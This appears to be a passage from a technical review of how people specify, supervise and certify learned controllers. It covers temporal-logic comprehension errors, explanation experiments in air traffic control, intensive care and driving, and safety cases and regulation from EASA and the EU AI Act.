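| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| Researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| Beginners who had only a textbook | 48% | 66% |
| Symposium attendees | 20% | 34% |

The groups did not all answer the same questions. Many symposium attendees had only 15 minutes, and their questions also covered a version of the logic for runs that end. But in every group, writing formulas was harder than reading them.

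The most common mistake in writing specifications was to leave out "always". Suppose a designer wants the cart's speed v to be at most 1 whenever its distance d from the wall is at most two cells, and writes "if d ≤ 2, then v ≤ 1". Without "always" in front, this formula applies only to the first state. A cart that starts at d = 10 satisfies it no matter how fast the cart later approaches the wall.

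Readers often misunderstood "until". For example, in the rule "the warning light is on until the door closes", the logic requires the door to close eventually, but many people thought it might never close. The formula also allows the light to stay on after the door closes, but others thought it must go off.

Even experts struggled to write "red is on exactly once" as a formula. A typical wrong answer was "eventually, red is on and from the next step it is always off". A red light that flashes five times and then stays off satisfies this formula, because the fifth flash meets the condition. Fourteen people in the 2024 study made this mistake, including some at the symposium.

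The error rates in the table help explain the Lincoln Laboratory results. Even researchers misread about one short formula in seven, and a specification usually combines several. The reader must also consider every run that the combination allows.

### Tools that show examples

A reader who struggles to imagine runs can have a computer generate them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which produces a signal that satisfies a given formula so users can compare it with what they meant. The researchers found it useful when writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations, but they report only their own experience. A single example can also mislead. For the cart's parking formula, the tool might produce a run that parks safely, and the reader would still miss the crash.

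*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a free online tutor that uses examples to correct mistakes. If a learner picks the wrong formula, the tutor shows a run that satisfies only one of the right and wrong formulas. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common error was again a missing "always". These figures show which mistakes persist, but measuring how much the tutor helps would require comparing it with other teaching.

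In the talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) present a method called PICK, which lets people choose a formula without reading any logic:

1. A language model turns an English description into several candidate formulas, and the program adds variants that contain common misconceptions.
2. The program finds runs that one candidate allows and another forbids.
3. The user says whether each run is acceptable.
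4. The program discards candidates that conflict with the answers, until one is left. If none is left, it reports a problem.

For "red is on exactly once", the program could show a light that flashes twice. A user who rejects this run eliminates the experts' typical wrong answer. In one study, people with essentially no knowledge of the logic had to classify a median of 8 runs with three candidates, 10 with seven and 13 with nine. This is a modest amount of work, but these counts don't measure how often people ended up with the right formula. The method also never shows a run that all the candidates allow. If every candidate for the parking cart stopped constraining it after step 10, the user would never see the crash.

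### Translation by language models

Language models can also translate between English and logic. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) presents a closed-loop method for translating English into signal temporal logic. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a way to check such translations. A model turns the formula back into English, and a judge model scores how well the result matches the original instruction in logic, timing and overall meaning.

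This can catch a wrong number or a missing "always", but not a mistake in the designer's instruction itself. If the instruction for the parking cart mentioned only the first ten steps, the formula would match it and still allow the crash. A translation into English also doesn't solve the reader's problem, since readers in the first experiment did no better with English than with formulas.

English can be ambiguous too. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) gives a requirement for a car's transmission: whenever the speed is above 50, the engine's rpm "should be below 3000 in three time units". This could mean that the rpm must be below 3000 at some moment within the three units, throughout them, or exactly when they end. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* warns that translation by language models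 needs accurate human supervision. However, the supervisor needs the skill that people lacked in these experiments.

Hurley and colleagues propose showing reviewers a varied set of runs that only just satisfy the specification. Signal temporal logic makes this possible because it gives each run a margin. The cart that crashes at step 11 comes as close to the wall as the parking formula allows, so its margin is 0 and a search for small margins could find it. But a cart that parks safely at d = 1 also has a margin of 0, so the display would have to show speed as well as distance.

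## Do operators decide better when they are shown explanations?

Operators usually have to decide whether to accept an action that a controller proposes, sometimes within seconds, rather than judge a whole specification. Researchers have tested whether explanations help with this decision in air traffic control, intensive care and driving.

### Acceptance and detection

The experiments measure several things that are easy to confuse:

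- acceptance: how often people follow the advice;
- trust: how far people say they would rely on the system;
- understanding: whether people know, or say they know, why the system gave the advice;
- detection: whether people reject bad advice while still accepting good advice.

Detecting unsafe actions matters most for safety, and a change in the acceptance rate is little evidence of better or worse detection. Suppose an operator supervises the cart and sees 100 proposed actions, 10 of them unsafe. Without explanations, the operator accepts 75 safe actions and 5 unsafe ones. With explanations, the acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90%. The explanations have helped if the ten extra actions are all safe, but the rate would rise by the same amount if five of them were unsafe, and the operator would then be accepting every unsafe action.

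More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Understanding the system is closer to what an operator needs, but it is not the same as detecting the system's failures. The xSRL experiment, for example, asked people to predict what an agent would do, not to stop it.

### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers usually have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart, or 1,000 feet apart in altitude. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes a study for the MAHALO project that recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the data of 32. Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts between two aircraft. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that proposed a new heading for one of the aircraft. They could accept the proposal or change it, and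 in Sweden they could also reject it.

The researchers varied both the advice and the display. "Personal" advice imitated the controller's own earlier solutions, and "group" advice imitated those of all the controllers. "Optimised" advice was not based on their habits and came from a reinforcement learning system designed to keep aircraft apart with little detour. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the third also included a text explanation giving the distance at which the aircraft would pass each other. Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display for each of two conflicts.

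The type of advice affected how often controllers accepted it and how much they agreed with it. The display had no significant main effect on any measure. But the advice that best matched a controller's style did not always win, as the agreement ratings show:

| Simulation | Advice with higher agreement ratings |
|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference |
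| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group, over optimised |

One reason may be that the personal advice was not closely matched to each controller. The researchers had too little data to train a network for each controller, so they looked for patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict. Most controllers had not solved it the same way each time. The optimised advice also differed between the countries, with a target separation of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden.

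In one case, conflict B in Italy, the display's effect depended on the type of advice. Agreement with group advice rose as the display became more detailed, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. This could be chance, because the researchers looked for such an interaction on four measures in each of four settings. Sixteen independent tests would produce at least one result this strong by chance about 16% of the time.

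The detailed display may simply have shown controllers more clearly that they disagreed with the advice. Westin and colleagues divided the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimised advice aimed for. With more detail, those with similar preferences generally responded as well as before or better, and the others generally responded worse. With the fullest display for conflict B in Italy, the median change to the proposed separation was zero in the first group and 2.57 nautical miles in the second.

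Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of poor advice, so designers should aim for informed decisions instead of agreement. Lower acceptance is therefore not a failure of the explanation if it results from controllers recognizing poor advice. The experiment can't show whether the displays helped controllers detect poor advice, because none of the advice was deliberately unsafe. Ratings of understanding also had little room to improve. In Sweden, at least three-quarters of controllers already gave ratings of 5 or 6 out of 6 with the plainest display for four of the six combinations of advice and conflict.

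An earlier experiment in Delft, with 16 participants, compared a display that listed the variables behind the advice with one that let people infer them. Acceptance, workload and frustration did not differ significantly between the two, but an experiment this small could have missed a small or moderate effect. The group that saw the list received more short-term collision alerts, which is a reason to measure safety directly.

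More detail can even make advice harder to understand. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested 11 experts and 10 students with solutions from a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly modifies its best candidates. One display showed only the solution, another added a heat map of the safe and dangerous areas the algorithm had explored, and a storyboard showed the solution step by step with alternatives.

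The experts rated their understanding of how the system had reached its solution at 4.0 out of 5 with the plain display, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard. The students' ratings were 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. Across both groups, the difference between the plain display and the storyboard was statistically significant. Trust did not differ significantly between displays. All 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. They had little training with the other displays, so practice might have changed their view.

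*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws design advice from these two projects. It recommends using transparency mainly for tasks without time pressure, and warns that transparency may not increase acceptance. Both points fit the results. But it also states that more transparency improves understanding, and neither experiment's ratings support that.

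### When do controllers want an explanation?

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight air traffic controllers to imagine that an AI system had proposed a solution to a conflict in a busy sector. The controllers then said whether they would need an explanation for each of 11 goals they might have.

All eight operators wanted an explanation to help them write a report, and seven wanted one to justify a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted explanations to learn from the system or to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Only four wanted one when they disagreed with the advice. Five said an explanation was unnecessary when they doubted whether to trust a new system, and one remarked that they would be sceptical of the explanation too.

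The controllers ranked safety as the most important goal and reports and communication as the least important. They most wanted explanations for work that happens largely after the decision. Seven of the eight saw no need for an explanation when they agreed with the advice. Skipping it saves time, but if the controller and the system have made the same mistake, the controller won't read the explanation that might reveal it. The controllers were judging an imagined system, so their answers show what they expect to need but not what would improve their decisions.

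Some designers already separate live displays from later review. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a timeline that lets controllers and instructors replay how an agent resolved each conflict. The timeline is meant for training and validation because that much detail would be an unnecessary burden during routine work.

A simpler display can still help people find mistakes. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while watching two agents, one based on rules and the other on optimisation. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. In one case, controllers saw that the rule-based agent treated one aircraft catching up with another as a risk, although their speeds differed by only 12 knots. They concluded that the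 agent was too cautious.

The optimising agent also displayed its full plans, which controllers found useful but hard to take in. Seeing an agent's reasoning sometimes lowered their trust, because it showed that the agent fell short of their professional standards. These findings are preliminary, and the study didn't test controllers without the display, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes they would have noticed without it.

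### Intensive care

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Physicians treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best dose for each patient. Researchers used the records of 17,083 patients to train the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how advice affects what 86 intensive care doctors prescribe. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients described on a computer. For each patient, the doctor saw no advice, the doses chosen by other doctors, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation. The explanation listed the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. The table shows how far average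 prescriptions with each kind of advice differed from those of doctors who saw the same patients without advice.

| Information shown | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendations changed what doctors prescribed, but adding explanations had no measurable further effect. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors did. Some commented that the listed data made little physiological sense. The experiment measured how much the advice changed prescriptions, not whether it improved them. It did not separate safe recommendations from unsafe ones, so explanations that helped doctors follow good advice and resist bad advice could have produced the same averages.

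The team later tested unsafe advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and an experimenter who played the nurse. Each physician saw six patients and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but presented them as coming from an AI system. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because the recommended dose was far too high or too low.

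Physicians then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

The paper's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped the advice, but none did so in the simulation. Physicians also asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations. Counting those requests as rejections would raise the rejection rate for safe advice from 29% to between 36% and 65%.

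Unnecessary stops matter more when unsafe advice is rare. Suppose a system gives 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them unsafe, and physicians behave as they did in the simulation. They would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and 2,871 safe ones, so 97% of the stops would be unnecessary. Physicians might stop less advice as they got to know the system, but they might then also miss more unsafe advice.

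Real errors may also be harder to spot than the extreme doses Festor and colleagues chose. They acknowledge that this choice could have inflated the stopping rate. The physicians had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them the system was untested on new patients. Two junior physicians decided to stop unsafe advice but changed their minds when the nurse argued for following it.

### Did the physicians use the explanations?

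All the physicians in the simulated ward saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them changed how often the physicians stopped unsafe advice. The screen showed four explanations: how much better the system rated its recommendation than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most influential pieces of patient data, and the three most influential training examples. All four concern the system's reasons for its recommendation, whereas an explanation of a constraint would show that a dose lies outside a safe range.

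Detecting a modest benefit would take a much larger experiment. If explanations raised the share of unsafe advice that physicians stopped from 83% to 90%, researchers would need about 370 unsafe recommendations with explanations and 370 without for an 80% chance of a significant result. If each physician saw two unsafe recommendations, the experiment would need about 370 physicians.

Eye tracking gives some indirect evidence. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of 19 of the 38 physicians. The AI screen drew an average of 704 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) when the advice was safe and 962 when it was unsafe. Fixations on the recommendation itself accounted for almost all of the increase.

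For the explanations, the average rose 25%, from 75 to 94, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that they had too few physicians to detect a difference. The study therefore found no clear sign that physicians relied more on the explanations when the advice was unsafe, but it does not show that they ignored them. Physicians also did not look back at the patient's chart and monitor more often after unsafe advice.

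Physicians' ratings of each explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it. Neither measure shows whether the explanation improved a decision. A physician may look at an explanation for a long time because it is confusing, or may quickly find the fact that settles the decision.

### Driving with a safety filter

In the medical experiments, people chose whether to follow the advice, but a safety filter changes the operator's action without giving them that choice. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested two such filters on 83 people in a racing simulator. One was a switching filter, which takes over at the last moment, and the other made the smallest change that satisfied its safety condition. Both used the same learned estimate of danger.

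Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with one of the filters or with none, and another five minutes without help. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance in the second session. The table compares the two filters in that session.

| | Smallest change | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 29 | 29 |
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
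| Average size of the change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The smallest-change filter intervened more often but more gently than the switching filter, and its drivers felt significantly more in control, found the ride smoother, and were more satisfied. If the average correction sizes cover only the moments when a filter intervened, the two filters corrected by nearly the same amount in total, 0.056 per unit of driving time for the smallest-change filter and 0.060 for the switching filter. In that case, the drivers' sense of control depended more on how the filter spread its corrections than on how much it corrected.

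The smallest-change filter kept failures close to zero, significantly below the rate for drivers without a filter. Its failure rate was lower than the switching filter's, but not significantly. Drivers' stronger sense of control with the smallest-change filter is therefore not evidence that it was safer than the switching filter.

Whenever either filter intervened, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of its correction. No group drove with a filter but without arrows, so the experiment can't show whether the arrows helped. Drivers with the smallest-change filter also saw arrows more of the time. Oh and colleagues reported no significant difference in how well people thought they understood the two filters' actions. They warn that visual cues might change driving behaviour in unintended ways.

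The trust ratings are hard to interpret for another reason: the unassisted drivers were rating help they only thought they might have received. Drivers with the smallest-change filter rated it as significantly more trustworthy than the unassisted drivers rated this supposed help. Trust in the two real filters did not differ significantly.

### Testing whether people catch bad advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) directly tested whether more explanation helps people detect bad advice. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an automated recommender that was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display also showed how the recommender had weighed conditions such as rain and how those conditions would affect each vehicle.

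| Experiment | Acceptance | Trust | Understanding | Detection of bad advice | Comparison with less or no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic, Westin and colleagues | Yes | No | Self-rated | No | Yes |
| Air traffic, Hurter and colleagues | Yes | Self-rated | Self-rated | No | Yes |
| Doctors at a computer, Nagendran and colleagues | As change in dose | No | No | No | Yes |
| Simulated ward, Festor and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
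| Racing, Oh and colleagues | No | Self-rated | Self-rated | No | No |
| Uninhabited vehicles | Yes | Self-rated | No | Yes | Yes |

With the more detailed display, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. This is better evidence for explanations than any result from air traffic control or intensive care. Students could also use the extra detail to check the calculation themselves, which a list of influential inputs would not let them do.

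Explanations can help operators make more correct decisions overall while causing them to catch fewer incorrect recommendations. Suppose 75 of 100 recommendations are correct. Without explanations, an operator accepts 60 of the correct recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 incorrect ones, making 75 correct decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 72 correct recommendations but rejects only 12 incorrect ones. The operator now makes 84 correct decisions but accepts 13 incorrect recommendations instead of 10.

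Earlier experiments suggest that this is a risk, although they do not show this exact pattern. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reviews two in which more detail made people better at telling good advice from bad, but mainly by helping them accept the good advice. In a third, people given more detail rejected less of the bad advice and became worse overall at telling the two apart. In a fourth, experimenters told participants how reliable the system was. More detail helped participants reject bad advice from a less reliable system, but not from a highly reliable one, perhaps because participants no longer examined the details closely. This is a serious problem for learned controllers, because engineers would normally deploy only those that seldom make mistakes.

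Showing students the system's confidence in each recommendation did not solve the problem either. When the displayed confidence was lower, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, with no overall benefit.

Nagendran and colleagues (2023) describe a test of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. In another study they cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports that in driving and other fields, explanations reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in others.

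Simpler information can also improve decisions. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people used an imperfect aid to avoid collisions between ships in a simulated task. Telling them beforehand which attributes the aid considered made them follow it more and perform better. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, remote operators supervised automated vehicles with a display that alerted them when a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. When the alert was absent, operators intervened more often, including when they didn't need to. The researchers had expected them to miss necessary interventions.

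An experiment on constraints would have to record what people decide before and after they see the advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this design to separate justified reliance from blind reliance. One of its measures falls when people abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. For the cart, operators could first choose an action at d = 5 and v = 2, then see a proposal to accelerate. Some would see only the proposal, and others would also see that the cart would then need three cells to stop and have only two. The experiment would also need safe proposals, to check that the explanation did not simply make people reject everything. Rieder and colleagues, whose decision trees explain why a shield blocks an action, name a user study as possible future work.

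## What evidence is needed before a learned controller goes into service?

Before a hospital or an airline uses a learned controller, someone has to weigh all the evidence about it, including any proofs, test records and experiments with operators. Developers can organise this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They start by identifying hazards, the ways the system could cause harm. They then turn each hazard into a constraint that someone can check, and present evidence that the system satisfies it.

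The cart's main hazard is arriving near the wall too fast to stop, and the matching constraint is "always d ≥ 1". The evidence could be a proof that the shield keeps the cart within its 36 safe states. That proof relies on a model of the cart, so the safety case also needs measurements of how far the real cart rolls while braking and how wrong its distance sensor can be. The safety case also needs a test showing that the shield checks every action before the motor responds.

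### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) to the AI Clinician, the reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. AMLAS links the hazards of a whole system to requirements on its learned part.

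No simulator of sepsis is good enough for exploring dangerous doses, so the researchers used clinical opinion and the literature to define four situations in which a dose would be clearly too low or too high. They counted how often doctors had given such doses in 984,269 decisions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records.

| Hazard | When the rule applies | Unsafe dose | How often doctors gave it |
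|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untreated low blood pressure | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 54% of 29,089 decisions |
| B. Too much vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| C. Too little fluid | Blood pressure at most 55 and venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
| D. Too much fluid | Blood pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15 and more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 ml per hour | 37% of 9,409 |

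Blood pressure here means the average pressure in the arteries. Venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is circulating. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

Doctors broke at least one rule in 21,489 decisions, or 21.8 per 1,000. (The four rows add up to exactly 1,000 more, which may be because some decisions broke two rules or because of an addition error.) For the same patients at the same moments, the AI Clinician would have broken a rule 20.4 times per 1,000 decisions. It did significantly better than the doctors on hazards A, B and D, and the difference on C was not significant.

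The researchers then retrained the policy to make it safer. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission. They added a penalty of 30 points, a figure they found by trial and error, for every recorded decision that broke a rule. The retrained policy broke a rule 19.2 times per 1,000, which is 12% less often than the doctors and 6% less often than the original policy. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably for patients whose low blood pressure would otherwise have gone untreated.

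### What a safety case could claim from these counts

These counts suggest that the retrained policy makes four kinds of error somewhat less often than doctors did, but it still made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, so they don't show that it avoids those errors. Festor and colleagues call the rules safety constraints, but training only penalized the policy for breaking them.

A short program could act as a shield and block every violation, because each of the four rules depends only on the patient's current measurements and the proposed dose, and at least one dose always satisfies all four.

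It is harder to establish whether the rules are right. Doctors broke rule A in more than half of the cases it covered, so either they routinely endangered patients or the rule labels some reasonable decisions as unsafe. The researchers found that doctors were more likely to break it when the patient was less ill in other respects, and suggest that the doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low blood pressure. The data probably also still included some patients near the end of life. Rule B has exceptions too, because doctors sometimes deliberately raise blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. A shield that always enforced these rules would therefore block some correct treatment.

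The researchers repeated the comparison with doctors at a range of blood pressure thresholds, because there is no agreed cutoff for "low". This guards against a conveniently chosen threshold, but it can't show that the rules capture what is dangerous.

The counts have other weaknesses as evidence:

- The researchers report the retrained policy's total on its training data, so the total doesn't show how the policy would do with new patients.
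- The policy never treated anyone. Its doses would change patients' conditions, and it might then face situations that are rare in the doctors' records.
- Hazard A accounts for about 70% of the doctors' violations and hazard C for less than 2%. A policy could become much worse on C while the total still fell, so a safety case needs a separate result for each hazard. The researchers do report one: the retrained policy improved on the original for three hazards, with no significant difference on the fourth.

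The effect on patients is also uncertain. Festor and colleagues used the doctors' records to estimate a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and about 0 for the doctors. The retrained policy's value includes the new penalties, so a lower value doesn't mean that more patients would die. But the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to judge a policy from decisions someone else made, and they did not assess the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions. Their conclusion that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly is therefore tentative.

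A safety case might rely on doctors to catch the remaining errors. In the later experiment in a simulated ward, physicians would have let about 17% of unsafe recommendations go ahead. Multiplying this by the retrained policy's 1.9% suggests that about 0.3% of decisions would end in an unsafe dose. That figure is probably far too low, because the doses in the ward were extreme. In hazard A, doctors themselves gave the unsafe dose more than half the time, so they would have little reason to object if the policy recommended it.

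Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient, and the AI Clinician as a proof of concept. They name further hazards that a finished system would have to cover, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure, and they did not test the system in the field. The method they used, AMLAS, was designed for supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, using a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding with anything.

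### Trials with the people who would use the system

Retrospective counts can't show whether a learned controller fits into real work. Valle, Lema and colleagues tested two learned systems in realistic simulations with staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation provider (*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*). One planned ground delays a day ahead so that no sector of airspace received more flights than it could handle. The other proposed changes of altitude, heading or speed to keep aircraft apart, and ran alongside SACTA, the platform that Spanish air traffic controllers use.

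Some checks were separate from the learned policies. The delay system had a fixed maximum delay for each flight. In the conflict system, one component projected each aircraft's path ten minutes ahead to find conflicts, and another checked whether aircraft followed their instructions. These components monitored the traffic but did not guarantee that an instruction was safe, and the display had a place for earlier instructions that had led to a new conflict.

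The staff could reject the delay system's plans only as a whole, so anyone who disagreed with one delay had to accept it or give up a plan that might relieve several sectors at once. A safety case that relies on human override should describe what the person can change, because the option to reject everything may be of little use under pressure.

The delay system provided a decision tree trained to copy the network and showed step by step how each plan had developed. Participants said they would not consult that much detail during operations, but thought it would probably be useful for certification and training. They saw little need for explanations even if the system acted by itself, and expected to gain trust in it by using it. They already use an algorithm called CASA to allocate delays, and trust it because it solves the problem, even though they can't see how it works.

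CASA shows that a good service record can substitute for an explanation in practice. A new or retrained controller has no such record, though.

In other areas, the published evidence is at an earlier stage. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini) describes a benchmark developed with grid operators. The researchers' own tests used a simulated grid with six substations and counted a cost whenever a power line exceeded 95% of its capacity. They reported average costs but not whether every line stayed within its limit. They consider explanations critical for deployment and call them an open challenge.

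*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* presents an assurance case study for an agent trained in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the airspace that London's area control centre manages. The simulation draws on data from more than 20 million flights, which gives the agent realistic traffic to learn from. A safety case would still have to show that the simulation responds realistically to the agent's instructions.

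### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

Conventional aviation software must be traceable, meaning that engineers can link each part of the code to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the millions of numbers in a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore proposed "learning assurance" (early version reported in Aviation Today, 2021). Developers must show that their data are correct, complete and representative, and that the trained system performs well on data it has not seen.

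This idea is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because the policy's actions determine which states it visits. If the cart's policy learns to brake early, the cart will rarely be close to the wall at speed, so a representative record of training would contain few of the states that matter most for safety.

EASA's 2024 concept paper covers machine learning systems that assist people or share tasks with them. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not yet definitive, but it has already applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next version, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. The comment period closed in August.

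EASA is developing formal rules separately. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says an authority should ask a developer in which conditions the system may operate, what evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme cases, and how the developer will detect problems after deployment. Users need to know the system's purpose, limits and assumptions, in as much detail as their situation requires. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs training, alerts and a realistic way to override the system and recover.

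The agency treats explanations for users separately from those for engineers and investigators. This fits the Spanish trials, where staff wanted less detail during operations than they thought certification would need.

### A standard that leaves out reinforcement learning

EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the draft, gave a target publication date of June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft due by the end of the month.

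The version in that presentation covers only supervised learning, and only systems that stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation engineers assign each function a level from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic, and the draft covers nothing above level C. It leaves human factors to other documents and reinforcement learning to a second version. EUROCAE plans to publish, by June 2027, an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require.

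A developer might try to fit a learned policy into the standard by training a second network to copy it, since copying is supervised learning. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, learned to copy a table of advisories. But accurate copying would not show that the original policy was safe, and a collision-avoidance system might need a level higher than C anyway.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act covers many more industries than aviation. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and lawmakers postponed most of these duties in July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. FEDIL (2026), a Luxembourg industry federation, lists the new dates:

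- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure, which could include a learned controller for a power grid;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, machinery and aircraft, which could include a commercial version of the AI Clinician.

In aviation, the Act works through the sector's own rules, and EASA's 2025 proposal is a response to it.

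Articles 9, 13 and 14 of the Act matter most here. Article 9, quoted in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, requires developers to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, which corresponds to the first step of a safety case. Article 13 covers transparency, including instructions to users about risks, and Article 14 covers human oversight as a way to prevent or reduce those risks.

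The EU AI Act doesn't prescribe a proof, a shield or a particular number of tests. Technical standards still to come will set out how developers can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). One specification on explanations, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), already exists and includes methods for evaluating them.

### Matching the evidence to the demands

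The table lists each main demand with the methods that could meet it and a question that someone still has to settle.

| Demand | Suitable evidence | Question to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identify foreseeable risks | A hazard analysis with testable constraints | When is the list of hazards complete enough? |
| Operate safely within stated conditions | A proof or a shield, plus measurements that support its model | How closely must the model match reality? |
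| Handle abnormal and extreme cases | A test record and a search for failures | What failure rate is acceptable, and at what confidence? |
| Tell users about limits and risks | Stated constraints, margins and reasons for blocked actions | Must developers show that users understand them? |
| Give people effective oversight | An experiment with safe and unsafe proposals | What share of unsafe actions must people catch? |
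| Detect problems in service | A run-time monitor and records of violations | How quickly must it raise an alarm? |

Suppose an authority accepts at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 flight hours. By the same reasoning as for clean test runs, a developer who wanted to show this at 95% confidence through flight tests alone would need about 300,000 hours without a failure. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 34 years. Simulation can supply the hours, but the authority then has to decide how much to trust the simulator.

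A shield written as conventional software can reduce this burden, because engineers can check it with established methods. The authority would still need evidence about the sensors, the world model and the backup controller.

Authorities must also decide how far to trust the tools that produce the evidence. EASA suggests that AI-based tools may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output. By the same reasoning, neural network verifiers are preferable if a simpler program can check their proofs.

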